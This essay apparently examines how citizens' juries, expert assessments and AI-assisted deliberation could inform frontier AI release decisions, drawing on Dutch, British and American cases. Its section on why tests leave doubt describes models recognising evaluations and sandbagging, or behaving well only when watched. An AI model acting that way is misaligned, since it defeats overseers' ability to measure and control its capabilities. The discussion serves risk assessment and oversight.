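- Researchers and companies persuade some critical campaign groups to join a shared forum. The groups hope to influence the products, the companies hope that the groups' presence will make the products legitimate, and development speeds up.

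The second scenario shows what the method can add. A safety assessment might show whether a rule reduced exposure to particles, but it would probably not show that the same rule favoured large companies. te Kulve and Rip used detailed versions of the scenarios in a workshop in early 2009. They recommend inviting people from every part of the supply chain, along with regulators, researchers and campaign groups, and asking them to work out what each would have to do for a better outcome.

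### What participants did two months later

The best evidence on whether such workshops change anything comes from a Dutch doctoral thesis by van Merkerk (2008). He studied lab-on-a-chip technology, which moves tiny amounts of fluid through channels on a chip to run chemical tests, for example at a patient's bedside. Between May 2005 and February 2006 he interviewed scientists, companies, insurers, potential users and others, and helped each write a scenario for 2010. Scientists and small companies saw roles for themselves in bedside testing that hardly anyone else mentioned.

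He then ran four workshops and interviewed the participants again two months later. About 85 per cent said their scenario had changed, at least in its details. About 75 per cent now took more groups or more issues into account in their work, and about a quarter of those had changed their strategy in some way. About half expected to respond differently to requests for collaboration.

Very little happened as a result of the workshops. A few people had arranged to meet or developed an idea further inside their own organisation, but nobody in the field had started anything with anyone outside it. One workshop had produced the kind of contact it was meant to create when a health professional complained of never being able to reach the right person at an insurance company, and the insurer at the table agreed that they should examine the costs and benefits together.

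Two months is a short time, and one scientist pointed out that he could change direction only when his current projects ended. The positive figures also need some caution, because they rest on what participants told a researcher about themselves while he was testing his own method, and people who have given up a day for a workshop may not like to say that they learned nothing. The findings show that the workshops changed how people thought about the technology, but not that anyone built a different chip as a result.

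Van Merkerk also compared four workshop designs, using each once. Two workshops included only scientists and companies, and two also included outsiders such as insurers and health professionals. In one workshop of each type, participants presented their scenarios, and in the other the group chose issues from the scenarios to discuss. The workshop where only insiders presented scenarios had the worst results. Participants spent a third of the session on one dispute, and only about 40 per cent of them later took more groups or issues into account. A few stubborn participants could explain the difference, since he ran each design only once, but his preference for a mixed group that chooses its own issues is sensible.

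When outsiders in the mixed groups asked whether something was technically possible, the insiders usually said it was, and the group moved on to who would pay. This saved time because the technical answer was not in much doubt. The same habit would be dangerous in a discussion of frontier AI, because developers are often unsure what their models can do and have an interest in the answer. A workshop on a new model would therefore need independent testers as well as the developer's engineers and the people the model might affect.

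### Assessors inside the laboratory

A workshop takes researchers away from their work for a day, and they may make their main choices before it or long afterwards. Two American proposals would keep assessors close to the research throughout.

*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) proposed that social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers from the start of a research programme. The social scientists would study how people responded to comparable technologies in the past, map current research, track public attitudes and media coverage, and run assessments with experts and citizens. They would do all four at once, so that researchers in the laboratory could investigate worries found in a survey. This approach relies more on history and surveys than constructive assessment does, and it does not involve experiments with the technology itself.

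One example is a proposal to release tiny crystals into polluted air, where their pores would trap pollutants. The proposal addresses public concern about dirty air, but people might also worry about breathing in the crystals. If researchers heard this early, they could study the health effects or look for another method before committing to the design.

Guston and Sarewitz also suggest how to check whether an assessment has influenced a technology. Researchers and assessors write a scenario of the effects they expect, and lay people discuss and revise it. The researchers and lay participants then keep diaries or give interviews, and the assessors track whether the technology follows the original scenario or the revised one. This would produce better evidence than a survey after a workshop, although a technology could follow the revised scenario for unrelated reasons. Guston and Sarewitz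 presented the approach as a hypothesis to test and expected that it might take decades to gain wide acceptance.

Erik Fisher developed a more modest method as a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. His Socio-Technical Integration Research programme has placed social researchers in more than 30 university and company laboratories in a dozen countries, usually for 12 weeks. The social researcher follows the ordinary work, asks the scientists about their choices as they make them, and reports observations back to them. A scientist who has to explain a choice of material, for instance, may notice an alternative or a side effect that nobody had considered.

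Fisher's group reports that some scientists became more aware of the social side of their work and deliberated more before deciding, and that some changed their laboratory practices or research direction. These effects go further than those of van Merkerk's workshops, perhaps because the visitor was there when the scientists could still act. Because Fisher's group organises the visits it reports on, independent studies would be useful.

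Being close to the decision seems to matter. The Human Genome Project funded a large programme of research on ethical, legal and social questions but kept it separate from decisions about the science. Kaplan and colleagues cite critics who called such programmes impotent for that reason. Fisher's method is limited by its small scale, because a visitor to one laboratory can influence the choices made there but not decisions about whether the field should exist or who should pay for it.

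### Where outsiders could still change a frontier model

An AI developer makes many choices before it decides on a release, and some of them are hard to reverse. Outsiders could usefully take part at four points, and they would need different information at each.

The earliest point at which outsiders could influence a frontier model is before training, when the developer decides what data to use, which abilities to pursue and what test results would make it stop. Outsiders would need to see the training plan, the intended uses, the expected abilities and the planned tests, but not the model's parameters, which do not exist yet. They could ask the developer to leave out certain material, add a test or set a threshold it had not considered. Anthropic's recent delay in training its next generation of models shows that a developer can make time for this if it wants to.

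During training, a visitor following Fisher's approach could sit in when staff discuss early results. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was too short for anyone to organise a workshop, but a visitor who already knew the project could have asked which results would lead the company to withhold the model from its own staff, and whether anyone had a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. The visitor would need access to meetings and interim test results, and would have to keep some of what they learned confidential.

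Outsiders might contribute most to the design of safeguards. A filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks will also block some people who are defending against them. A technician at a small hospital may phrase a question less expertly than a specialist at a large software company, and be refused more often. The developer's engineers may not know this, but the technician would quickly notice it when using the model. To help, outsiders would need to try the model in a secure setting, see examples of what the filter blocks, and know how often it makes mistakes. They could also comment on the rules for the model's behaviour, on which developers can consult a much wider public.

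The last point is staged access, when only selected partners have the model and the developer can still change who gets it next, on what terms and when. Outsiders would need to know how the developer chose the partners, whom it turned down, what went wrong during the trial and what would have to happen before access widened. Guston and Sarewitz argue that people can manage an unpredictable technology by taking small steps, watching the results and correcting mistakes. This advice suits a model that runs on the developer's computers but not an open-weight release, which nobody can correct afterwards. Outsiders would have to do all their work before the weights were released.

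Scenarios like those for food packaging could help at this stage. In one scenario for a model that can find software flaws, the developer might serve a few large partners indefinitely while small hospitals and local utilities wait. In another, the government decides who gets access, and companies with good government connections do best. In a third, the developer, software maintainers and small operators agree on a timetable for widening access and on who will help the small operators install fixes. Participants could then say what each of them would have to do, and by when, to make the third scenario more likely.

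### Power, capture and the option to stop

All of this depends on what the developer is willing to show. In the Dutch cases, outsiders had influence mainly where companies and officials wanted their help. When the Dutch cabinet held a year of open discussion in 1996 about extending Rotterdam's harbour, many senior figures from government and industry stayed away and gave their views only after it ended. Schot reports that 71 per cent of the participants surveyed said citizens had little influence on the outcome.

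te Kulve and Rip respond to a critic, van Oudheusden, who warned that such events may simply reproduce the views of the most powerful people present. They reply that some people dominate any discussion, and that organisers can write the differences in power into the scenarios, where participants can examine them. They add that organisers should be open about their own aims and about what they have had to negotiate with their sponsors. This is honest, and it may help weaker participants to see what they are up against. But it does not give them any more power. An AI company that understood perfectly well that small hospitals were losing out could still leave its plans unchanged.

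The developer's assumptions may escape examination too. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) supports bringing communities into the design of fusion power plants, but finds that organisers seldom ask the developers to state their own values. In a workshop on an AI model, the developer should have to explain what it hopes to gain from a release and which risks it considers worth taking before asking other participants for their views.

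Participants who do gain influence may lose some of their independence. A campaign group that has spent months improving a safeguard will find it awkward to tell the public that the model is still too dangerous, and the company can point to the group's involvement when others complain. The companies in te Kulve and Rip's third scenario were counting on this. Schot sees shared responsibility as a strength, because developers now blame users for bad effects and users blame developers. That describes the problem fairly, but a campaign group that attends a few meetings should not have to share the blame for a product it does not control.

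Participants may still have reason to take the risk. After the protein-food project, the environmental and consumer organisations felt better equipped to deal with biotechnology in future, so they gained knowledge as well as approving the standards. Participants could also protect themselves by taking funding from someone other than the developer and by keeping the right to publish their disagreements and to leave.

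The most serious objection is that constructive assessment assumes the technology will go ahead. Schot describes public resistance as a sign that a design needs more work, which leaves little room for people who do not want the technology at all. The food-packaging scenarios have the same bias. In one, nanotechnology makes little progress because nobody coordinates, but nobody in any of the scenarios weighs the evidence and decides against the technology.

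The harbour discussion shows that organisers can avoid this. The cabinet had asked whether Rotterdam needed more space, and the proposals ranged from 2,000 hectares to none. The organisers concluded that there was general agreement that it was short of about 1,000 hectares. Opponents were free to argue against the project, and non-governmental organisations disagreed with this conclusion, saying that companies could clean up and reuse polluted land instead. The government decided to build, but it also ordered studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour. Schot thinks it would not have ordered these studies without the discussion.

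People who want to stop a technology may do better outside the process. Brian Wynne, who studies science and society, argues that research on genetically modified plants changed direction mainly because of fierce public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, in which protesters destroyed publicly funded field trials, and that social scientists who took part in the debate had much less effect. This doesn't justify destroying experiments, but it suggests that scientists changed course when opposition made their work harder, and that discussion alone would probably not have been enough.

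An AI developer that invited outsiders in early could at least include stopping among the options. One scenario should be that the company does not train the model, or trains it but never releases it, and participants should work through who would lose and who would be safer. The developer should also say before training begins what evidence would persuade it to choose that course, because it will be much less inclined to accept any such evidence once it has spent the money and its competitors are close behind.

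## Can these methods keep pace with model releases?

Outsiders who join a project before training have months to influence it. Once the model is finished, the developer may want to release it within weeks. A lay panel that starts at that point has to recruit members, teach them the subject and hear witnesses before the release decision.

### How often new models come out

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps between these six releases range from 28 to 97 days and average just over seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 18 November.

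Anthropic's strongest models come out slightly less often. Claude Mythos Preview reached its first partners on 7 April 2026, followed by Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of nine to twelve weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also list three models from its other lines in just over two weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Developers also tend to respond to rivals' releases with their own. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 prompted a series of releases in late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 following within about a month.

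*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted the flagship models released by seven developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. On average, a new model came out every 38 days in 2023, every 29 days in 2024 and every 14 days in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the developers released 23 more, or about one every eight days.

Most of these releases are small improvements. The investor Tunguz tracked the best score of any model on an index combining many tests, and counted a rise of three points or more as a large step. Since November 2025 the typical gap between large steps has been about three and a half months. This figure is more useful to an assessor, because a release that adds little hardly needs a new assessment. But it can be misleading, because a model with an ordinary overall score may still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

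### How long the methods take

The table gives the time each method has needed in practice, including the time to recruit people and prepare.

| Method | Recruitment and preparation | Meetings or study | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OTA assessment | Included in the total | Research, two or three panel meetings and outside review | 1 to 2 years |
| Danish consensus conference | 6 to 18 months | 8 days over about 3 months | 9 to 21 months (about 6 for some early ones) |
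| ECAST deliberation | Included in the total | 1 day at each site | 18 months to 3 years |
| Citizens' jury, South Australia | About 5 months, including a smaller first jury | 6 days over three weekends | About 6 months |
| Deliberative poll, South Korea | About 2 months | 1 month | About 3 months |
| Constructive workshops on lab-on-a-chip | 9 months of interviews | 4 workshops | More than 9 months |
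| Danish hearing with experts only | 1 to 2 months | 1 hearing | 1 to 2 months |

South Korea's poll is the only lay process here that would fit between two large steps in AI capability, and it had the support of a national government. None would fit into the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 order allows the US government. The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

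### A jury that starts on the first day

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model on Monday 4 January 2027, and officials begin to organise a citizens' jury that morning. The 30 days end on Tuesday 2 February. A very brisk schedule might look like this:

- **Friday 8 January:** An oversight committee has agreed on the question, and invitations go out to randomly chosen addresses.
- **Friday 22 January:** The two weeks for replies end.
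- **Monday 25 January:** The organisers have drawn the jury, confirmed the members and sent them a briefing pack.
- **Monday 8 February:** The jurors have had two weeks to read the pack, as ECAST's participants do. The window closed six days ago.
- **Saturday 13 to Sunday 28 February:** The jury meets on three weekends in a row, hears witnesses, votes and writes its report.

The jury delivers its verdict 26 days after the window closes. Officials can settle the jury's question and choose the jurors in time, but the jurors cannot finish their reading, and the hearings, the report and the government's reply all come afterwards. A 14-day window would close before all the replies to the invitations had come in. The 90-day window in the May draft would have lasted until 3 April and left the government nearly five weeks to respond.

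Officials could hold the hearings on five consecutive days, from 27 to 31 January. But the jury would be limited to people who could leave their jobs and families at two days' notice, and the witnesses would have had about three weeks to test the model. The government would get the report two days before it had to act. It would also have posted letters to thousands of members of the public about a model that the developer might not have announced yet.

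A jury has more time if it can also use the partner stage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026 and opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. A jury that started on 7 April and kept to the schedule above would have reported on 1 June, eight days before the public release. Nobody could have planned for this, because Anthropic had set no date. The partner stage can also be far shorter. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations first and would reach paying customers "in the coming days".

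### Settling the rules in advance

Citizens could instead deliberate on rules that apply to many releases, and leave experts to apply them to each model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, tried this for more than a decade. Its expert committees compare each treatment's cost with the health it produces, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council to advise it on questions the committees could not settle by calculation, such as whether a year of life should count for more in a child than in a pensioner.

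In *NICE*, a history based on interviews and archives, Atkinson and Sheard trace the Council to the government's worry about whether the public understood why NICE had turned down several well-known drugs. NICE considered holding citizens' juries, but it did not want lay people second-guessing its committees on particular drugs, so it confined the Council to general questions. According to one of NICE's directors, the philosopher Norman Daniels objected that this was not true deliberation unless the public got involved in individual decisions.

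NICE advertised for Council members in eight national and more than 70 regional newspapers in August 2002. About 35,000 people expressed an interest and 4,437 applied. A contractor chose 30 who matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity, social background, disability and region, and who had no professional stake in health care. NICE paid the members and replaced up to a third of them at a time. The Council first met in November, three months after the advertisements appeared. Open University researchers observed the Council for two years and put its cost over that time at just under £470,000.

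The first meeting went badly. NICE had asked the panel which factors to consider when judging "clinical need", and on the second day the members made the facilitators leave so that the panel could work out what the question meant. The researchers also found that the four members from ethnic minorities spoke significantly less than average. Choosing a representative panel therefore doesn't ensure that its members contribute equally.

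The Council's advice reached the committees indirectly. Haslam (2016), in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*, written while he chaired NICE, explains that members heard experts over two days and that NICE published their report for comment before its board discussed it. The board then used the conclusions in *Social value judgements*, a document meant to guide every committee. Under one of its eight principles, NICE had to give reasons whenever it rejected a treatment that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, or accepted one that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000. Under another, NICE could restrict a treatment to one age group or sex only if there was clear evidence that it worked better for them, if the law required the restriction, or if there was some other reason of fairness.

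It is hard to find a decision that the Council changed. Tony Culyer, a health economist on NICE's board, told Atkinson and Sheard that the Council's meetings reassured the board when members agreed with what NICE was already doing, but "I don't think we ever changed very much". He also called the Council very expensive. Culyer had earlier credited it with influencing NICE's thinking about age. The economist Alan Williams argued to the Council that the young should have priority over the old, and said he convinced about a third of the members. Brian Brown, a plumber who served on the Council for four years, thought NICE was still struggling to decide what to do with its output. The Council's reports often summarised different opinions without resolving them, which gave the board little to act on.

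Atkinson and Sheard write that the Council stopped meeting in 2014, although NICE lists a report from November 2015 on the use of anonymised care records. NICE never formally abolished the Council, but quietly removed it from its website in about 2019. Key staff had left, and one of the founders thought there was a limited number of general questions to ask, though Culyer disagreed. In 2019 NICE started a successor, NICE Listens, which holds occasional events in the style of a citizens' jury.

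Meanwhile, NICE's practice had moved away from the document the Council had helped write. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, shows that NICE gave its committees more and more fixed rules. In effect, it raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY for some life-extending treatments for people close to death, and to between £100,000 and £300,000 for some very rare conditions. One Council report had asked NICE to let committees consider how severe an illness was without using a formula. In January 2020 NICE replaced *Social value judgements* with a shorter set of principles, which focus much more on procedure and largely leave out the new rules and the reasons for them.

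A similar council on frontier models could recommend how long defenders should have exclusive access to a model that can attack software, who counts as a defender, and what the developer must show before it widens access. Officials or company executives could apply these recommendations within 30 days because the council would already have done the slow part of the work. To avoid NICE's problems, they would have to explain publicly any departure from the recommendations, and the council would have to see how they had applied them to real models. The council's questions should also be narrower than "clinical need".

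Even good rules cover only the abilities people have thought of. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and a council meeting a year before Mythos Preview might have missed the danger too.

### A trained panel on call

A standing panel could handle some of these surprises. Its members would already know what a capability evaluation is and would have signed confidentiality agreements. In the January example, they could read the testers' first results in the week of the 18th and meet on the next two weekends. They could then report on the 31st, two days before the window closed, though this would still be too late for a 14-day deadline.

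These methods could not keep pace with every model release. At the rate Segreto found in early 2026, a panel that spent four days on each flagship release would be working full time. A panel that met only for large steps in capability would meet three or four times a year, which is a lot to ask of volunteers but manageable if members are paid and rotated from a pool. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which models qualified.

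Members who serve for years may lose their lay perspective. NICE worried that its Council would tell it what it wanted to hear, so it hired an outside company to run the meetings and kept replacing members. The Open University researchers still noticed that members tended to behave like students when experts addressed them. A panel about AI would probably hear from the same few testers and company staff each time, so members would get to know them and might come to trust them too easily.

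A panel can also run short of members when it has little to do, as Cambridge's oversight committee on genetic research soon did. Frontier models give a panel plenty of work, and it could use any quiet months to review earlier decisions and practise on old models.

### Quick studies by experts

Experts can assess a technology faster if they don't involve citizens. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment published a study of ChatGPT and similar systems in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI launched the chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office published a two-page paper on generative AI that June, as part of a series of short explainers for Congress. Both documents took less time to write than had passed since ChatGPT's launch.

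The German study was very quick by the standards of technology assessment, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March. The study could still help legislators, because its main subjects, such as the use of chatbots in schools, didn't depend on the model version. It came much too late to inform a decision about releasing GPT-4 or the earlier model.

A short study would be most useful if most of it were written beforehand. Researchers could keep an up-to-date account of matters such as who maintains important software, how quickly hospitals install fixes and which defences work, then add a few pages when a new model arrived. The US government's testers could supply the measurements. The update might take days, and it would give a standing panel something independent to read alongside the developer's system card. It would not establish how much risk the public would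 accept, and experts in a hurry may substitute their own judgement by using a phrase such as "manageable risk".

### Deliberating online with AI

Software can also speed up the citizens' part of the work. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Landemore proposed a worldwide deliberation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last.

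1. AI models question huge numbers of people through the chatbots they already use, and combine the answers into a short statement of what most people want AI to do and never to do. Landemore expects a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They test its reasons and replace those they find unconvincing.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the earlier texts. This takes years.

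Landemore would prefer to start with in-person assemblies, and proposes the quick tier only because time may be short. There is good evidence that the interviewing can be fast. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in a single week. But they were all customers of one company, and each talked to a machine, so nobody had to answer another person's argument.

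Landemore raises the main objections herself. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent and understated moral differences. A model that summarises the world's opinions could therefore replace some of them with its own. It is also hard to see how a model turns millions of answers into one text, and the developers who own the models have an interest in the result. She suggests running a debate between several models and recording the disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Her main remedy is human deliberation in the later tiers, which is also the slowest part of the process.

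Her plan would produce general principles, so even its fastest tier could not judge a particular model in 30 days. Other systems aim to help smaller groups reach a conclusion. In the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, participants write down their opinions and a language model drafts a statement that they might all accept. They criticise the draft and the model revises it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Such a system could therefore help participants write their report, which takes up the last two days of a consensus conference. But they would still have to read, think and reply, and a statement that everyone likes may be a poor judgement of the evidence.

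Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, removes that limit by letting AI agents deliberate in people's place. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement and ranks the statements other agents propose. The platform combines the rankings to choose the winning statement. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

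The agents' opinions resembled one another too closely. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with 1 meaning nearly identical. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview with the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably did not come from using a single model. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive either. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people may sometimes agree, but the pattern suggests that the agents partly filled gaps with what language models tend to write.

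Users could correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents revised one. A few of the others may have been happy with what they read, but many probably never looked. The winning statements, which most agents recognised as their own view, tended to be vague. Statements lost support when they named a responsible body or a deadline, which is the kind of detail a release decision needs.

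A more basic problem with sending an agent is that the person it represents learns nothing unless they read about the discussion afterwards. Jurors sometimes change their minds because of what they hear, as many young South Koreans did about the reactors. If the agents endorsed a release, the developer could cite thousands of participants, most of whom had never considered the question.

AI can save time by interviewing participants. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice interviewer that held more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. It asked people about their lives and their views on minimum wages and hiring. In an experiment with 181 people, some could then explore a map of the participants' positions and hear recordings of them explaining the experiences behind their views. Everyone saw decisions that went against their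 preference, and those who had used the map trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate. They were not consistently more willing to talk to the people they disagreed with.

These participants were paid online workers, and nothing real depended on their decisions. The owner of a small company whose customers' data had leaked after a release would be harder to reassure. The three systems also share a researcher, Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so tests by unconnected groups would be useful. Still, a standing panel could use interviews like these to learn in a couple of days what hospital technicians or local officials feared from a new model, and its human members could then question some of the interviewees directly.

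### Should the release wait for the panel?

All four approaches treat the release date as fixed and try to make assessment quicker. It would be reasonable to move the release date instead. If a society needs two months to decide whether it accepts a risk, the developer can wait two months. The length of the window is a political choice, as the change from 90 days to 30 shows. Developers also delay releases when they think it worthwhile. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed down GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that its cyber capabilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. A company that can delay a release for its own tests can also delay one for a jury. The argument is strongest for open-weight releases, where a mistake is permanent. Some people go further and want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development as a whole.

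The usual objection to delaying a release until a panel has met is that rival developers will not wait. Even if a government made every developer in its territory wait for the same panel, models would still arrive from abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This average covers many skills, so the gap for any one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

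Four months is enough for the eight-week jury in the January example, and for South Korea's three-month poll. While the jury meets, trusted partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. A nine-month consensus conference would be less useful, because by the time it recommended keeping a model from the public, people could probably download a similar one.

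## What can citizens judge when a model's capabilities are uncertain?

More time would not give a panel all the evidence it wants, because some effects of a new model become clear only after people have used it for months. By then, people may depend on the model. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

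Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the trouble with leaded petrol or air pollution. Today the effects are obvious, but too much else depends on the car for anyone to change it quickly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people don't know a technology's effects early on because these appear only once people have deployed it widely and built social and economic activities around it.

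A frontier model can go through both stages in months. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on government orders in June 2026, the model had been public for only three days, so few businesses are likely to have come to rely on it. A shutdown a year later would probably have been much worse for its users.

Collingridge advised people to choose options they could correct, and he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect much of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong.

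By this standard, staged access to a model on the developer's own computers is better than general release, but only if the developer watches how partners use the model, asks them what went wrong and is willing to withdraw it. A developer that only waits two months before opening access has postponed its decision without making it easier to correct. An open-weight release does much worse, because the developer may learn of a mistake within days and still be unable to recall the copies.

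But some of Collingridge's advice favors open weights. He preferred many small units to dependence on a few large ones, because small units leave people more choice. Similarly, a company that can run its own model does not depend on one supplier. This is an advantage for most models, but it matters less when a model could help someone do great harm, because a choice of suppliers does not help anyone undo the harm.

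Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution. He adds that a faster and less flexible course may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS. This is a fair objection to staged access too, because small hospitals have to wait for a model so that its release stays reversible. Croy proposes only that developers always include some correctable options among those they pursue. For a release decision, this would mean showing the panel at least one reversible form of release, with an estimate of what it would cost and who would pay.

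### Why tests leave doubt

Such an estimate requires predictions, which for frontier models rest largely on capability evaluations. These evaluations record what a model did under particular conditions, so they may miss capabilities that a panel needs to know about.

Testers may underestimate what a model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it takes skill and effort. A model that fails a hacking test after one simple request may pass if it has the right software, many attempts and several days. A determined attacker will go to that trouble, so a test with weak elicitation can make a model seem safer than it is.

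A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. It could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when it detects that someone is checking. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for misaligned systems but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. It also examined the model's internal workings for signs that the model had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it, since testers could not find this by reading its answers.

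Even good tests can go out of date. After release, users connect the model to new software and find better ways to instruct it, so it can do more even though its parameters have not changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, for later gains in capability and for safeguards that people get round. It finds that developers often leave no such margin.

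Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. A model trained on the test questions will score too well, and an undefended practice network is easier to attack than a real one. A panel therefore cannot assume that every result understates the danger.

Even after months of work, Anthropic had considerable doubt about its conclusions on Mythos Preview. It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It also reported "substantial uncertainty" about its low estimate of the risk from novel weapons.

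Anthropic also says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It recommends that developers instead make "a strong argument" for safety, but acknowledges that they may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is. Citizens therefore cannot approve a decisive test in advance, but they can say what a strong argument would have to include, how much doubt they would tolerate and what should happen if the testers disagree.

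### Facts for experts, values for citizens?

A common response to this uncertainty is to have experts establish what the model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and to have citizens decide how much risk is worth taking.

There are good reasons to have experts assess the danger and citizens decide whether to accept it. Twenty jurors cannot check whether a model can find flaws in an operating system, so their vote on the question would be worthless. A security researcher can check, but her training gives her no special authority to decide that rural hospitals should bear a risk so that software companies can benefit. The division also makes it clearer who is responsible if a release goes badly, because people can ask whether the experts misjudged the danger or the citizens knowingly accepted it. NICE followed a similar principle when it asked its Citizens Council about fairness and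 left decisions on particular drugs to expert committees.

Brian Wynne, a critic of expert-led debate on genetically modified crops, objects that experts make value choices in work that is supposed to be factual. Before anyone can measure a risk, somebody has to decide which harms to look for, what to compare the technology with, and who has to prove what. Experts often make these choices without noticing, and citizens then receive a question that is already partly answered. Genus and Stirling draw on Wynne's work to warn that events to which officials invite the public may reinforce earlier political decisions instead of examining them.

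AI companies' safety frameworks give his objection a good deal of support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 of them for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Most of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most gave no reason for leaving out the others. Cohere did give a reason for excluding the risk that models might act autonomously or copy themselves, saying that studies of how likely this was did not yet have mature methods.

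Cohere may well be right about the studies. But its reasoning puts the burden of proof on the people who fear a risk, because the company doesn't have to guard against it until someone has measured it properly. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry instead have to make the case that their models are safe enough. Given the same thin evidence, a developer could release a model under Cohere's rule but not under the one Anthropic recommends, and further testing would not show which rule is better.

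The choice of a baseline raises the same difficulty. Many developers now estimate marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use different baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier time, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If every developer compares its model with the strongest one already on sale, each release may appear to add very little danger while the total keeps growing.

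Jurors need to see the choices behind test results, but they don't need to vote on the results themselves. Experts could explain in a page or two which harms they looked for, what they compared the model with, how they treated missing evidence, and how different choices would change their conclusion. The panel could then accept every measurement but reject the experts' choice of comparison.

### What two British juries made of AI

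The best-documented example of lay people weighing this kind of choice about AI predates ChatGPT. In February 2019, one jury in Manchester and another in Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the questions and the juries' answers in detail.

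The organisers advertised mainly on a job website, received 451 applications and chose 18 people for each jury. They matched the jurors to the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the jurors' attitudes towards automated decisions with those in a national survey, so that enthusiasts or sceptics would not dominate. Each juror received £500 for five days' work, plus £25 for expenses. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. Both juries saw the same presentations and could question all the witnesses.

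The jurors compared three imaginary systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert. All 36 jurors voted on which system to use for each of four purposes.

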